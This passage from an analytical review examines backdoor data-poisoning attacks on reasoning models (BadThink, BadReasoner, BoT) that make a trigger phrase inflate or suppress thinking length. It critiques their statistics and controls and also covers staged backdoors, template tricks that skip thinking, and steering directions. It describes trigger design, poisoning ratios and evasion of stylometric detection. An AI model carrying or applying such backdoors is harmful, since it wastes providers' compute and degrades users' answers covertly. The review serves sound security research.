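The attacker sets a minimum length, C, for the passage, and the main experiments use values of 20,000 and 40,000. The paper gives the unit of C inconsistently, as words in the main text, characters in the appendix on generating the passage, and tokens in a later appendix.

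The passage lengths of 20,000 and 40,000 match the rest of the set-up only if they are in characters. Training sequences were limited to 16,384 tokens, so a passage of 20,000 tokens wouldn't fit, and neither would one of 20,000 words, which is roughly 26,000 tokens. At about four characters per token, 40,000 characters is around 10,000 tokens, which is also the length that Liu and colleagues give for a typical triggered response. So the two passages were probably about 5,000 and 10,000 tokens long.

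This does not affect the inflation ratios, because the researchers measured the traces themselves in tokens. They report no separate limit on output length during testing, but they accept that a provider's token cap would limit the effect.

### The inflation ratios

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned six open reasoning models on 500 examples each, 30% of them poisoned. The trigger was the sentence "Painstakingly reexamine your ratiocinations." They tested the models on MATH-500 and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Each table cell gives the result for the 20,000-character passage, then for the 40,000-character one. The accuracy columns show the change in the percentage of correct answers when the trigger was present.

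| Model | MATH-500 inflation | MATH-500 accuracy | GSM8K inflation | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 9.71 → 17.58 | −21.43 → −37.06 | 33.72 → 62.58 | −44.44 → −81.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 9.50 → 14.88 | −14.29 → −8.37 | 39.97 → 63.85 | −26.67 → −5.33 |
| OpenR1-7B | 8.64 → 10.73 | 0 → −9.09 | 30.01 → 51.26 | 0 → −26.67 |
| Light-R1-7B | 12.44 → 16.44 | −13.33 → −23.08 | 35.87 → 57.40 | −40.00 → −85.71 |
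| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 7.10 → 17.12 | +4.95 → 0 | 34.08 → 54.79 | 0 → 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 9.35 → 12.14 | 0 → −7.69 | 34.62 → 59.55 | 0 → 0 |

The attack success rate was 100% in every case except one, where it was 94.87%. Traces this long easily pass the test of being more than twice the normal length. (The main text compares each trace with the median clean trace and the appendix compares it with the clean trace for the same question, but at these ratios the difference hardly matters.)

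The ratios are about four times higher on GSM8K than on MATH-500. Liu and colleagues suggest that GSM8K questions are shorter and less structured, and so invite more open-ended reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the passage has the same length whatever the question. If the model writes a passage of P tokens and then its normal trace of n tokens, the inflation ratio is about

1 + P/n

With a passage of 10,000 tokens, the ratio is about 63 if the normal trace has 160 tokens, 15 if it has 700 and 5 if it has 2,500. This matches the pattern in the results. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, where the problems are much harder and normal traces are long, the researchers got ratios of only 4.83 and 5.03. They don't say which passage they used for these tests.

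So the highest ratios come from the easiest questions. A ratio of 63.85 on word problems probably means that the model wrote about 10,000 tokens of padding and then solved each problem in its usual 160 or so, rather than that it did 64 times as much thinking. On MATH-500, Zhu and colleagues found that the original DeepSeek-R1-7B averaged 3,298 tokens, and adding 10,000 tokens to a response of that length would only quadruple it. The ratio of 14.88 implies much shorter normal traces, perhaps because the two studies used different baselines or because easy questions pull up an average of ratios.

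### Do the answers stay correct?

According to the abstract, BadThink lengthens the trace while "preserving the consistency of final outputs". The table supports this for the 14B and 32B models, which lost accuracy in only one of eight tests, by 7.69%, but not for the smaller models. With the longer passage, the 1.5B model lost 81.73% on GSM8K and Light-R1 lost 85.71%. Whether these are percentage points or relative losses, the triggered models can have solved at most about 18% and 14% of the problems. The loss was more than 20% in 9 of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and passage length.

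The table almost certainly reports accuracy changes as the triggered model's accuracy minus the original's, so a negative number means a loss, although the appendix defines the change the other way around. Under the appendix's definition, Light-R1 would have improved by about 86 points, so the original would have solved fewer than 15% of a set of grade-school problems. That is very unlikely for a 7B reasoning model, since DeepSeek-R1-7B solved 94% of similar problems in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

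A more serious problem is that Liu and colleagues used only 15 questions for each model and dataset, so one question is worth almost 7 points. Many figures in the table are multiples of 1/13, 1/14 or 1/15, which fits 15 questions with up to two removed. A loss of 7.69% is probably one question out of 13. On samples this small, a gain or loss of 10 points means very little. DeepSeek-R1-7B lost 26.67% on GSM8K with the shorter passage and only 5.33% with the longer one, which looks like noise. The collapses of the 1.5B model and Light-R1 are too large to dismiss as noise.

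The researchers also removed "stochastic outliers or degenerate traces" from the results to make the measurements more reliable, but a backdoor that fills the trace with padding might itself cause degenerate traces. If some of the discarded responses had looped or never reached an answer, the real accuracy on triggered questions would be lower than the table shows. The paper doesn't give the number of responses removed in each test.

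Liu and colleagues attribute the small models' errors to "resource saturation or attention fragmentation" from very long traces, though they ran no experiment to test this. A small model would plausibly struggle to return to a question after 10,000 tokens of unrelated text. The passage itself may also confuse the model. The printed excerpt contains the words "The problem states that there is a series of", followed later by formulas about fractals, and a weak model could easily continue with that imaginary problem instead of the user's. The cause is hard to determine without examples of the wrong answers.

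Size can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek-R1-7B and Light-R1 are the same size and did very differently on GSM8K with the longer passage. In the appendix, the researchers advise attackers to use a shorter passage on small models. On GSM8K, passage lengths of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 gave inflation ratios of about 3.84, 7.54 and 14.04, and every triggered trace still counted as a success. The researchers say shorter passages keep the 1.5B model's accuracy more stable, but they give no accuracy figures for these tests.

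### Repeating the reasoning instead

The repetition method is a baseline, tested only on DeepSeek-R1-7B. If the model copied the pattern exactly, training on three copies of the reasoning would make it write three, and so on, but the actual ratios were quite different.

| Copies in the training data | MATH-500 inflation | GSM8K inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.73 | 5.83 |
| 6 | 2.82 | 8.43 |
| 9 | 36.89 | 141.25 |
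| 12 | 46.04 | 203.60 |

The ratio on MATH-500 jumps from under 3 with six copies to almost 37 with nine. With nine, the model seems to repeat itself with no natural end instead of copying a certain number of times. One possible cause is the 16,384-token limit on training sequences. Nine copies of a long trace may not fit, and if the software cut them off at the limit, the model would have trained on repetitive traces with no closing delimiter and no answer. In that case, the attack would have accidentally reproduced P-DoS.

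Liu and colleagues conclude that the refined passage gives better control over length, and their results support this. They also claim that it makes the answers more stable, which is much less clear. The 7B model lost between 12% and 29% of its accuracy with nine or twelve copies, and between 5% and 27% with the refined passage, which lengthened the reasoning far less. With three or six copies, the model lost at most 6.67%.

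### Can a reader tell the padding from real reasoning?

The researchers tested this with a stylometric classifier, a program for telling two kinds of text apart by style. It used six features of each trace: variety of vocabulary, average word length, the share of common words such as "the", average sentence length, variation in sentence length, and the amount of punctuation. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. The classifier identified 88.89% of traces correctly when the attack used repetition and 66.67% when it used the refined passage.

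The direction of the result is believable, since text that repeats itself nine times has a very limited vocabulary. The exact numbers are less reliable. They equal 8/9 and 6/9, so the held-out set may have contained only nine traces, in which case the difference is only two traces. The researchers don't state the set's size, so it could also have been a larger multiple of nine.

It's also strange that the classifier did so badly on the refined passage. Vocabulary variety, measured as the number of different words divided by the total, falls as a text gets longer because writers reuse words, so a trace of 10,000 tokens should stand out from one of a few hundred even if the style is identical. The failure to pick this up suggests that the classifier had too few examples to learn from. The test also left out the two most obvious clues. Length was not among the six features, and the same passage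 should turn up in many triggered traces, which anyone could see by comparing several of them.

### How much poison BadThink needs

Liu and colleagues also varied the poisoning ratio from 0.1 to 0.4 on two models, using the longer passage and MATH-500. Every triggered trace counted as a success at every ratio. The inflation ratio was 17.33 at a poisoning ratio of 0.1 and 17.05 at 0.4 for DeepSeek-R1-7B, and 10.05 and 10.36 for the 32B model. Neither model shows a real trend. The researchers say that inflation scales smoothly with the poisoning ratio on the larger model, but it rose slightly up to 0.3 and then fell back.

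So 50 poisoned examples out of 500 worked as well as 200. Zhu and colleagues had trouble at a ratio of 0.1 when BoT's trigger was an ordinary phrase, but not when it was a string of unrelated tokens. BadThink's trigger is grammatical but contains the rare word "ratiocinations", so it may work more like the unrelated tokens. The appendix describes an attacker who poisons a small part of someone else's data, but the researchers never tested a ratio below 0.1.

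### Is a recited passage reasoning?

Most of a triggered trace in BadThink is deliberately unrelated to the question. Liu and colleagues require that the added passage contribute no concrete logical steps. The printed excerpt opens with a statement that understanding the structure of the problem is important, without identifying the problem. It then introduces a general equation about functions and ends with the dimension of fractals. A model trained on 150 different traces that all begin with this text can memorize it, and then only has to reproduce it when the trigger appears.

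The researchers did not measure how much of the passage reappears word for word in triggered traces, which would be the most direct test of recitation. The indirect evidence favours recitation, since the inflation ratios are consistent with the model adding a block of roughly fixed length to every trace. A model that was really overthinking, and kept doubting its work, would probably add more text on hard problems, where there is more to doubt.

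*Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) found that models trained on poisoned reasoning often ignored it when they wrote the answer, and still answered correctly. The paper tentatively suggests that the markers around the thinking trace and the answer switch the model between behaviours it learned separately. Something similar could be happening in BadThink, where the trigger may switch on the recitation and normal reasoning may take over when it ends. That would explain why the larger models mostly kept their accuracy. It would also make BadThink an awkward fit for the category of overthinking, where Zhang and colleagues place it, because the extra text isn't really about the task.

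The distinction doesn't change how many tokens the provider has to generate, but it does affect what an attacker can do with the backdoor. BadThink's attacker sets the amount of padding when writing the passage, and each request with the trigger then gets about that much. Yi and colleagues wanted a backdoor that the attacker could adjust with each request by making the trigger stronger or weaker.

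## Can a trigger set how much longer a model reasons?

BadReasoner, which Yi and colleagues posted in July 2025, lets an attacker choose how much extra reasoning each request causes. The attacker adds the word "TODO" after the question and repeats it to get more reasoning. On MATH-500 problems, the backdoored DeepSeek-R1-7B wrote an average of 254 tokens without the trigger, 704 with one "TODO" and 859 with two. But the unmodified model writes about 3,300 tokens on the same problems, according to Zhu and colleagues. The trigger does adjust the length of reasoning, but the researchers' own fine-tuning seems to have already shortened the reasoning of the models they tested.

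### One repetition, one extra check

The attacker starts with a question and a short, correct solution. To make a poisoned sample of strength S, the attacker adds "TODO" S times to the question and has another model, DeepSeek-Chat, extend the solution with exactly S "refinement steps". Each step opens with a phrase such as "Let's double-check" or "To be more thorough", then goes over the calculation again or tries another method. The original solution stays at the start of the trace and the answer doesn't change. With x, r and y standing for the question, the solution and the answer, the training set contains three kinds of example:

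x → open, r, close, y

x + TODO → open, r, check, close, y

x + TODO TODO → open, r, check, check, close, y

The added text is about the question, unlike BadThink's all-purpose padding, so no two poisoned traces share the same block of text. This makes them harder to spot by comparing them with each other. The attacker has to generate each trace separately but doesn't need many. Yi and colleagues used 100 examples of strength one, 100 of strength two and 100 clean ones, a poisoning ratio of 0.67. That is higher than in the main experiments on BoT or BadThink, and it suits an attacker who publishes a tampered model.

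Training on two trigger strengths makes the trigger adjustable. If the set contained only clean examples and examples with one "TODO", the model could do well by adding a check whenever the word appears. With both strengths in the set, it also has to distinguish one "TODO" from two. Traces for one "TODO" and for two follow the same pattern until the end of the first check, where one closes and the other starts a second check. The number of "TODO"s in the question is the best predictor of which comes next, so training pushes the model to use it. The clean examples have the same effect at an earlier point, since their traces close as soon as the solution is finished.

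The model therefore has to learn a decision at only a few places in the trace. Once it has written "Let's double-check", it usually continues with the check, because reasoning models write such passages anyway. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), which describes an open reasoning model, similarly suggests that openings such as "Alternatively, ..." lead a model into longer reasoning, and that training on long traces makes the model write them more often, though its developers say they don't fully understand the mechanism.

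### Longer with every repetition

Yi and colleagues tested five models on 100 questions from each of three sets: GSM8K, MATH-500 and CoT-Flan, which mixes commonsense and logic questions. They also fine-tuned a clean version of each model on the 300 original examples, without triggers or added checks. The table gives the backdoored models' average output in tokens and the percentage of questions they answered correctly with zero, one and two "TODO"s.

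| Model | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 135 → 315 → 458 | 66 → 76 → 80 | 254 → 704 → 859 | 45 → 61 → 64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 142 → 315 → 421 | 81 → 80 → 81 | 236 → 778 → 898 | 42 → 72 → 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 136 → 322 → 417 | 86 → 82 → 85 | 243 → 680 → 871 | 46 → 69 → 76 |
| Marco-o1 | 171 → 330 → 427 | 74 → 75 → 76 | 261 → 756 → 892 | 32 → 64 → 61 |
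| QwQ | 162 → 313 → 424 | 87 → 87 → 88 | 269 → 759 → 891 | 49 → 78 → 78 |

The output grew with each repetition in all 15 combinations of model and question set. On CoT-Flan, it rose from 62–87 tokens to about 200 and then to about 275. The word "TODO" does not have this effect without the backdoor. When the researchers added it to GSM8K questions for the clean DeepSeek-R1-7B, the average output fell from 150 tokens to 129 with one "TODO" and 130 with two.

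Two repetitions of "TODO" gave DeepSeek-R1-7B an inflation ratio of 3.4 on both mathematics sets and 4.5 on CoT-Flan, well below BadThink's ratios of up to 64. The increase wasn't proportional to the number of repetitions, although Yi and colleagues describe it that way. On MATH-500, the first "TODO" added between 437 and 542 tokens, depending on the model, and the second added between 120 and 191. The second also added less than the first on the other two sets. If each repetition added one more check of the same length, the two increases would be about equal.

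### A jigsaw puzzle at three strengths

The one example that Yi and colleagues print suggests why. Kalinda and her mother are working on a 360-piece jigsaw puzzle. Kalinda places 4 pieces a minute and her mother places half as many, and the question is how many hours they will need. Her mother places 2 pieces a minute, so together they place 6 and finish in 360 / 6 = 60 minutes, or 1 hour.

Without the trigger, the backdoored DeepSeek-R1-7B solves this problem in 117 tokens and answers 1. With one "TODO" it writes 289 tokens, including a passage that begins "To be more thorough" and verifies the combined rate by breaking it down. With two it writes 368 tokens, double-checking the calculations and then trying an alternative approach to confirm the result. The answer is still 1 both times, so the extra checks only waste tokens, as the attacker intends.

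In this example, the first "TODO" added 172 tokens and the second added only 79. The trace without a trigger goes straight to the arithmetic, while the one with two triggers opens with "Let's begin by calculating Kalinda's mom's rate". The trigger seems to add checks and also switch the model from a terse style to the fuller prose of DeepSeek-Chat, which wrote the poisoned traces. The style would change only once, at the first repetition, so that repetition would add more tokens. The change would matter most on MATH-500, where a terse solution leaves out more working. This is a guess from a single example, but it fits the averages in the table.

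### Fewer samples and a fourth repetition

Yi and colleagues tested how many poisoned samples the attack needs on DeepSeek-R1-7B with GSM8K, keeping the 100 clean examples and varying the number of poisoned samples at each strength from 15 to 100. With 20 samples per strength (40 poisoned examples in a set of 140), two "TODO"s produced longer output on average than one, and the gap widened as they added samples. Because the test only compares averages, 20 samples per strength is the point at which the model begins to tell the strengths apart, and the full effect takes more.

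The attack also worked when the trigger was the phrase "what do you think?" and when the trigger came at the start of the question. Repeating either trigger makes it more conspicuous, though. Someone might end a question with "what do you think?" once, but probably not three times in a row. Yi and colleagues chose "TODO" as a low-frequency word, which is fair for arithmetic questions, but programmers constantly write it in their code as a note to themselves. If a coding assistant had this backdoor, they might set it off by accident every day.

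In another test on GSM8K, the researchers trained all five models on one, two and three repetitions of "TODO", with 100 examples of each, then tried four. The output was longer still. A model could pass the earlier tests by memorising a separate response for each number of repetitions, but it would have none for four, so the models had apparently learned that more repetitions mean more reasoning.

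It is less clear whether the models count the triggers. A model might do one check for each "TODO", or it might only become less likely to stop as the repetitions increase. Average length can't distinguish these possibilities. The number of checks in each trace could, but Yi and colleagues don't report it. They also don't report an attack success rate, so an average of 859 tokens could come from responses of similar length or from a mixture of short and very long ones. Four repetitions is also only one step beyond the training data, and no test covers ten or fifty.

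The more recent *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that damages a model's reasoning in four stages. In the first, the reasoning and the answer are both correct. In the second, the reasoning leaves out a necessary step. In the third, it contains an error, and in the fourth, the answer is wrong too. A small program outside the model counts the trigger words that appear over a series of requests, counting each word only once, and inserts one of four hidden tokens to select the stage.

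Imu and colleagues claim to be the first to give a language-model backdoor several intermediate stages, and their table of earlier attacks leaves out BadReasoner. The claim holds for stages that build up over a conversation, but BadReasoner produced intermediate degrees of an effect more than a year earlier, using only the model's weights. In the newer attack, software that the attacker has to install on the victim's system does the counting, and the model only has to respond to four separate switches. A developer who downloads a BadReasoner model gets the whole mechanism.

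### Why did accuracy go up?

On MATH-500, the first "TODO" raised accuracy by 16 to 32 points, depending on the model, whereas an attack that adds useless reasoning should leave accuracy roughly unchanged. The second "TODO" changed it by between −6 and +7 points, which is within the noise for 100 questions. On GSM8K, only DeepSeek-R1-7B improved clearly.

Yi and colleagues report even larger gains in some cases because they compare each backdoored model with the clean fine-tuned model given the same trigger. With two "TODO"s, the backdoored DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 64% on MATH-500 and the clean model scored 28%, a gain of 36 points. But the clean model scored 38% without the trigger, so part of the gap comes from the meaningless "TODO TODO" lowering its score. The backdoored model scored 19 points higher with the trigger than without it.

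The researchers suggest that the models did better because they thought for longer. That is probably right, but then "redundant" is a poor description of the extra text. If one more check turns 30 wrong answers in 100 into right ones, the model wasn't thinking enough without it.

The clean fine-tuned models show the same problem. They scored between 32% and 49% on MATH-500, with average outputs of 233 to 272 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 38%, while Zhu and colleagues measured the same model at 92.8% before any fine-tuning. They also measured QwQ at 90.6%. Differences in scoring might explain some of this gap, but not why a model that normally writes thousands of tokens averaged 272.

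### Fine-tuning had probably shortened the reasoning already

The training data probably caused this. Yi and colleagues mention that the original reasoning in their three datasets is mostly under 500 tokens long. It seems to consist of the datasets' own reference solutions rather than traces from a reasoning model. In the jigsaw example, the untriggered trace repeats a sum inside double angle brackets, a notation found in GSM8K's reference solutions, so DeepSeek-R1-7B had evidently learned to imitate them. Training on 300 such examples would teach a model to reason briefly on every question, whether or not the examples contained a backdoor.

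The lengths also suggest that the backdoored models copy the length of their training examples. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on their own validation questions, the original DeepSeek-R1-7B averaged 1,957 tokens and the original Marco-o1 only 889. After Yi and colleagues' clean fine-tuning, the same two models averaged 272 and 248 tokens on MATH-500. With two "TODO"s, all five backdoored models averaged between 859 and 898 tokens. Models with such different original lengths would be unlikely to converge this closely otherwise.

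Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. DeepSeek-R1-7B with BoT's backdoor kept its accuracy on ordinary questions, and its average output on the validation questions fell only from 1,957 tokens to 1,487. The main difference is that BoT's clean examples contained long reasoning, while BadReasoner's contained short reasoning.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also quickly change how a model reasons. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, trained four open reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers came with explanations but no thinking traces. On new chemistry questions, one of them, Qwen3-8B, stopped producing usable traces while its accuracy kept rising. On GSM8K, which was not in the training data, it still wrote a complete trace for 60% of questions and got 98% of those right, compared with 80% overall. The model could still reason well, but did so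 less often. This only partly matches BadReasoner, because Yi and colleagues' data contained short traces instead of none.

Shorter reasoning doesn't always mean worse answers. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), QwQ-32B answered each training question ten times, and the researchers fine-tuned copies of an ordinary model on the shortest, longest or a random response. The copy trained on the shortest responses thought less and did slightly better on mathematics than the one trained on random responses. So the model learned the length of its examples, as seems to have happened in BadReasoner, but without the loss of accuracy.

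The difference may come from what the short traces leave out. Even QwQ's shortest response contains a strong model's complete reasoning, while a reference solution omits the false starts and corrections. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), a study of training data for reasoning models, removing the self-reflection from a set of long traces cut their average length from 11,600 tokens to 300, which is close to the length of the untriggered traces on MATH-500 in BadReasoner.

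Yi and colleagues' fine-tuning on answer-key solutions seems to have made the model's reasoning worse as well as shorter, so length doesn't explain the whole loss of accuracy. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports results for a 7B R1 model trained with a penalty on long outputs. Under the strongest penalty, it averaged 133 tokens on GSM8K and got 87.6% of answers right. Yi and colleagues' backdoored DeepSeek-R1-7B used almost the same number of tokens without a trigger and scored 66%. On MATH-500, the penalised model scored 78.9% with 816 tokens, while the backdoored model with two triggers scored 64% with 859. The two studies may have scored answers differently, and a sample of 100 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points.

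### The missing control

Yi and colleagues don't report the length or accuracy of the original models, so their results don't show whether two "TODO"s make a model reason longer than it did before the attack. The simplest way to find out would be to run the original DeepSeek-R1-7B on the same 100 MATH-500 questions with the same scoring. If it averaged 3,298 tokens, the figure from Zhu and colleagues, the triggered model would write only about 26% as much. The two might be closer on GSM8K, where the 7B R1 model in the length-penalty experiments averaged 429 tokens under one of the milder penalties and the backdoored model wrote 458 with two triggers.

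The same comparison matters for stealth. Yi and colleagues conclude that the backdoor barely affects accuracy on normal questions, but they compare the backdoored model with the clean fine-tuned model. A developer choosing a model from a public hub would compare it with the original, and would be unlikely to pick a copy of DeepSeek-R1-7B that gets 45% on a test where the original gets 93%.

A stronger experiment would also repeat the attack with full-length traces. The attacker would have DeepSeek-Chat add the checks to the model's own reasoning, which is thousands of tokens long, so the clean examples would teach the model to keep its normal reasoning. The inflation ratio might then be much smaller. Two "TODO"s added about 600 tokens on MATH-500, which would lengthen a 3,298-token trace by less than a fifth. If each further "TODO" added about 150 tokens, the attacker would need roughly 20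 in total to double the trace. Checks on longer reasoning might be longer, so these figures could underestimate the attack.

No later work appears to have run either experiment. BadThink comes closest, since Liu and colleagues trained on long responses from a reasoning model and compared accuracy on normal questions before and after training. With the refined passage, accuracy changed by at most 13.33 points, or two questions in 15. But they calculated inflation by dividing the length of the triggered trace by that of the same backdoored model's untriggered trace, not the original model's. Their ratios on GSM8K imply untriggered traces of about 160 tokens, well under the 429 of the mildly penalised R1 model, so fine-tuning may have shortened their baseline too.

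Even so, BadThink's triggered traces often exceeded 10,000 tokens, about three times what the original DeepSeek-R1-7B writes on MATH-500. An attacker can evidently make a model write more than it did before, at least by having it recite a long passage. Nobody has shown that an adjustable trigger can do the same by adding checks to reasoning of normal length.

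## Why is the length of reasoning easy to implant?

BoT's backdoor fired on every test question after training on 40 poisoned examples, and BadReasoner's trigger began to work at two strengths with 20 examples of each. None of the attack papers tested why so little data is enough. The best-supported explanation is that the length of a thinking trace depends on one token, the closing delimiter. Researchers have shortened and lengthened traces by manipulating that token, without any poisoned data. The backdoors may work the same way, but nobody appears to have looked inside a backdoored model to check.

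### An empty thinking block

Zhu and colleagues took their idea from jailbreaks that force a chat model to begin its reply with "Sure, here is". A model that has started to comply usually continues. They suspected that a reasoning model whose response began with an empty thinking block would likewise go straight to the answer.

To test this, Zhu and colleagues edited the template that wraps a user's message so that every response began with both thinking delimiters and nothing between them. They did not change the weights or the questions. On AIME 2024, all seven open models they tried skipped their thinking on at least 90% of the problems, and four skipped it on every problem. Output length and accuracy both fell by about 78% on average, relative to normal. Zhu and colleagues call this the "unthinking vulnerability". If a template already adds the opening delimiter, as DeepSeek's does, adding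 only the closing one has the same effect.

On the same seven models and problems, BoT's triggered backdoor did almost the same damage, reducing accuracy by an average of 78%, although it shortened the output more, by 92%. Most of the harm on hard problems therefore seems to come from the empty block, which can be produced without training. The model only has to learn from the poisoned data when to close the trace.

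This suggests where the training does its work. For a poisoned sample, supervised fine-tuning minimises

−log P(close | x + trigger, open) − log P(y | x + trigger, open, close)

where x is the question and y the answer. The first term is large before the attack, because a reasoning model almost never closes its trace immediately. The second is probably much smaller, because the model can already write an answer after an empty block. Most of the pressure to change therefore falls on a single token. This is an inference from the template results, since the researchers didn't report the two terms separately.

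### Strings that switch thinking off

Zhu and colleagues also found short strings that stop a model from thinking when added to the end of a question. A search program starts with a meaningless string and repeatedly swaps its tokens, keeping the changes that make an empty thinking block more likely. The search needs a copy of the model's weights but doesn't alter them.

With a separate string for each question, the method worked on 86% to 100% of MATH-500 questions across eight models. The search took 8 rounds for the smallest R1 model and 170 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The researchers attribute this difference to more capable models being harder to attack, but QwQ doesn't fit that explanation. It took only 20 rounds, though it has about as many parameters as the largest R1 model and scored highest of the eight on AIME.

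The strings also work beyond the questions used to find them. One string found with ten MATH-500 questions worked on 92% to 98% of the other 490, depending on the model. Strings found on two sizes of R1 worked on a third size for 75% to 94% of MATH-500 questions. These models are closely related, so this doesn't show that a string would transfer to an unrelated model, and the researchers didn't test closed models.

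Asking two small R1 models to skip their thinking barely worked, even though the instruction told them to begin with the two delimiters. The delimiters evidently have their effect when they are at the start of the model's own response, and asking the model to write them there is not enough. Searches have found strings that get the model to write the delimiters when placed in the user's message. A trigger has to do the same thing, and poisoning the training data lets the attacker choose a natural phrase instead of searching for a string that works.

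Inserting the closing delimiter also ends a trace that is already under way. Zhu and colleagues built a tool in which a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the trace every 200 tokens and inserted the delimiter once the reasoning looked sufficient. On MATH-500, this cut the token counts of four R1 models by 69% to 74% without reducing their accuracy. Developers can therefore control length from outside the model by deciding when the closing delimiter appears. Making a trace longer means delaying that token, and the evidence for how this happens inside a model comes from other experiments.

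### Models with a built-in switch

Many newer models let users turn thinking on and off or limit its length. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, stops thinking when the user's message contains a particular short tag. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers can also train a model to keep to a requested number of thinking tokens. A backdoor in such a model might be very easy to implant, because the attacker would only have to teach it that the trigger means the same as the tag.

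A built-in switch for turning reasoning off can't explain the published results, because none of the backdoored models had one. Marco-o1 came closest, since it often obeyed a request not to think, but BoT's trigger worked about equally well on it and on DeepSeek-R1-7B, which almost never obeyed. However, both success rates were so close to 100% that they would hide a difference in how much poisoned data each model needed.

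A better test would compare a model whose thinking can be turned off with one that always thinks, and count how many poisoned samples it takes to implant the backdoor in each. No such comparison appears to exist. Turning thinking off during training doesn't seem to confine a backdoor to the non-thinking mode. *Thought-Transfer* cites a study in which researchers trained backdoors into reasoning models with reasoning disabled, and the backdoors still worked when reasoning was enabled again.

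### Is there a direction for length?

At every token, each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called activations, which represent what the model has processed so far. Researchers often find that a property of the text corresponds to a direction in these numbers, so that adding a fixed list of numbers strengthens the property and subtracting it weakens it. If the length of reasoning has such a direction, a backdoor's trigger would only need to shift the activations along it.

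Sheng and colleagues found evidence that a reasoning model's activations contain a good estimate of the length of its reasoning before the reasoning starts. They studied open models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations at the opening delimiter, before it had written any reasoning, and trained a linear formula to predict the length of the trace from them. On mathematics problems left out of the training, the predicted and actual lengths had a correlation of over 0.8.

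That result alone is weak, because harder questions get longer traces. A formula that recognised difficulty would predict length well even if the model never used the information to decide when to stop. The researchers therefore also tried to change the length. They computed

r = average activations on hard questions − average activations on easy questions

and added a multiple of r to the activations while the model was reasoning:

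new activations = old activations + λr

Negative values of λ, down to −0.2, shortened the thinking trace and usually lowered accuracy, while the length of the final answer stayed the same. Positive values, up to 0.2, lengthened the trace, and a moderate positive λ raised the average score on three sets of mathematics problems by 0.5 to 2.4 points, depending on the model.

The change acted mainly through the closing delimiter. Adding r lowered the model's score for this token, and subtracting r raised it. The effect on the token that ends the whole response was much smaller.

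A small change in that score can have a large effect on length. Suppose a model closes its trace with probability p at the end of each paragraph. The average trace would then have 1/p paragraphs, which is 50 at p = 0.02 and 100 at p = 0.01. A backdoor could halve such a small probability by lowering the token's score by only about 0.7, because the odds are multiplied by e raised to the change in score. Real models don't close their traces at random, so this is only a rough guide to how a slight push at every paragraph could double the cost of a request.

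Other work has found similar controls by different methods:

- *ThinkEdit* (2025) derived a length direction from 1,000 grade-school problems and used it to steer three reasoning models toward longer or shorter traces. One of them was built on Llama, which matters because Sheng and colleagues worked mainly with models based on Qwen.
- *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) subtracted the activations for short reasoning from those for long reasoning, and used the difference to control length in models that also process images.
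- *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) searched a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model for the neurons that most affected the length of its output. Scaling up the top 1% of them gradually shortened the output.
- *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) steered a model toward or away from a group of directions associated with the end of reasoning. Moderate steering changed the length fairly smoothly, and gentle steering changed accuracy by only about 1%.

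*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) found the direction in a model's activations from which a linear probe could best predict a question's difficulty, then steered along it at nine strengths. The average trace stayed between 38,000 and 41,000 tokens at every strength. Steering along a random direction, or one at right angles to the first, had no more effect. The paper concludes that a question's difficulty can be read from the activations, but that this direction doesn't cause the reasoning to change.

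This result is compatible with that of Sheng and colleagues, who did change the length using a direction they obtained by averaging instead of fitting a formula. Many directions can predict the same thing, and the one that predicts it best need not be the one the model uses. The traces were also far longer in the later paper, so the models or the problems must have been quite different. But the result means that a direction's success in predicting length shouldn't count as evidence that it controls length, and that steering experiments need a random direction for comparison.

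There is decent evidence that simple internal changes can adjust reasoning length in several models, but no direct evidence that a backdoor uses them. Researchers could test this by measuring whether the trigger moves a backdoored model's activations along the length direction, then subtracting that movement to see whether the backdoor stops working. The result might differ between attacks. BadReasoner looks like a good candidate for using this direction because its effect is graded, whereas BadThink's model seems to recite a memorised passage, which needs no general control over length.

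### Do correct answers make the poison easier to learn?

The poisoned samples in these attacks keep the correct answer, so they don't contradict what the clean samples teach about mathematics. This might make the behaviour easier to learn, because the model doesn't have to give up any knowledge.

Some results from *Thought-Transfer* support the general idea. The paper changed the thinking traces of 10 examples in a set of 1,000, without changing the questions or correct answers, and used the set to train a 14-billion-parameter model to reason. When the altered traces promoted a made-up chemistry textbook, the model recommended it in 79.0% of answers about study materials. When they taught a false idea about aromaticity, a basic chemistry concept, the error appeared in 43.0% of relevant answers. A second pair of tests used chemistry examples to influence answers about online privacy. An advertisement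 for a VPN service appeared in 69.0% of answers, and a false claim about the anonymity that VPNs provide appeared in 22.0%. The paper suggests that the false ideas had to compete with correct information from the model's earlier training, while the advertisements didn't.

No fact about the world determines how many tokens a model should spend on a problem, so implanting a length backdoor is more like implanting an advertisement than a false idea. It still conflicts with reasoning models' strong habit of thinking before they answer, which BoT's backdoor has to overcome whenever the trigger appears.

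A trigger also lets a model learn behaviour that conflicts completely with the clean data, because the model can still behave normally whenever the trigger is missing. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, successfully implanted backdoors that made models produce gibberish, switch from English to German, or comply with harmful requests that they otherwise refused. A backdoor therefore doesn't have to preserve correct answers to be easy to implant. Correct answers more clearly help the attacker by making the backdoor harder to notice.

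### Does repetition sustain itself?

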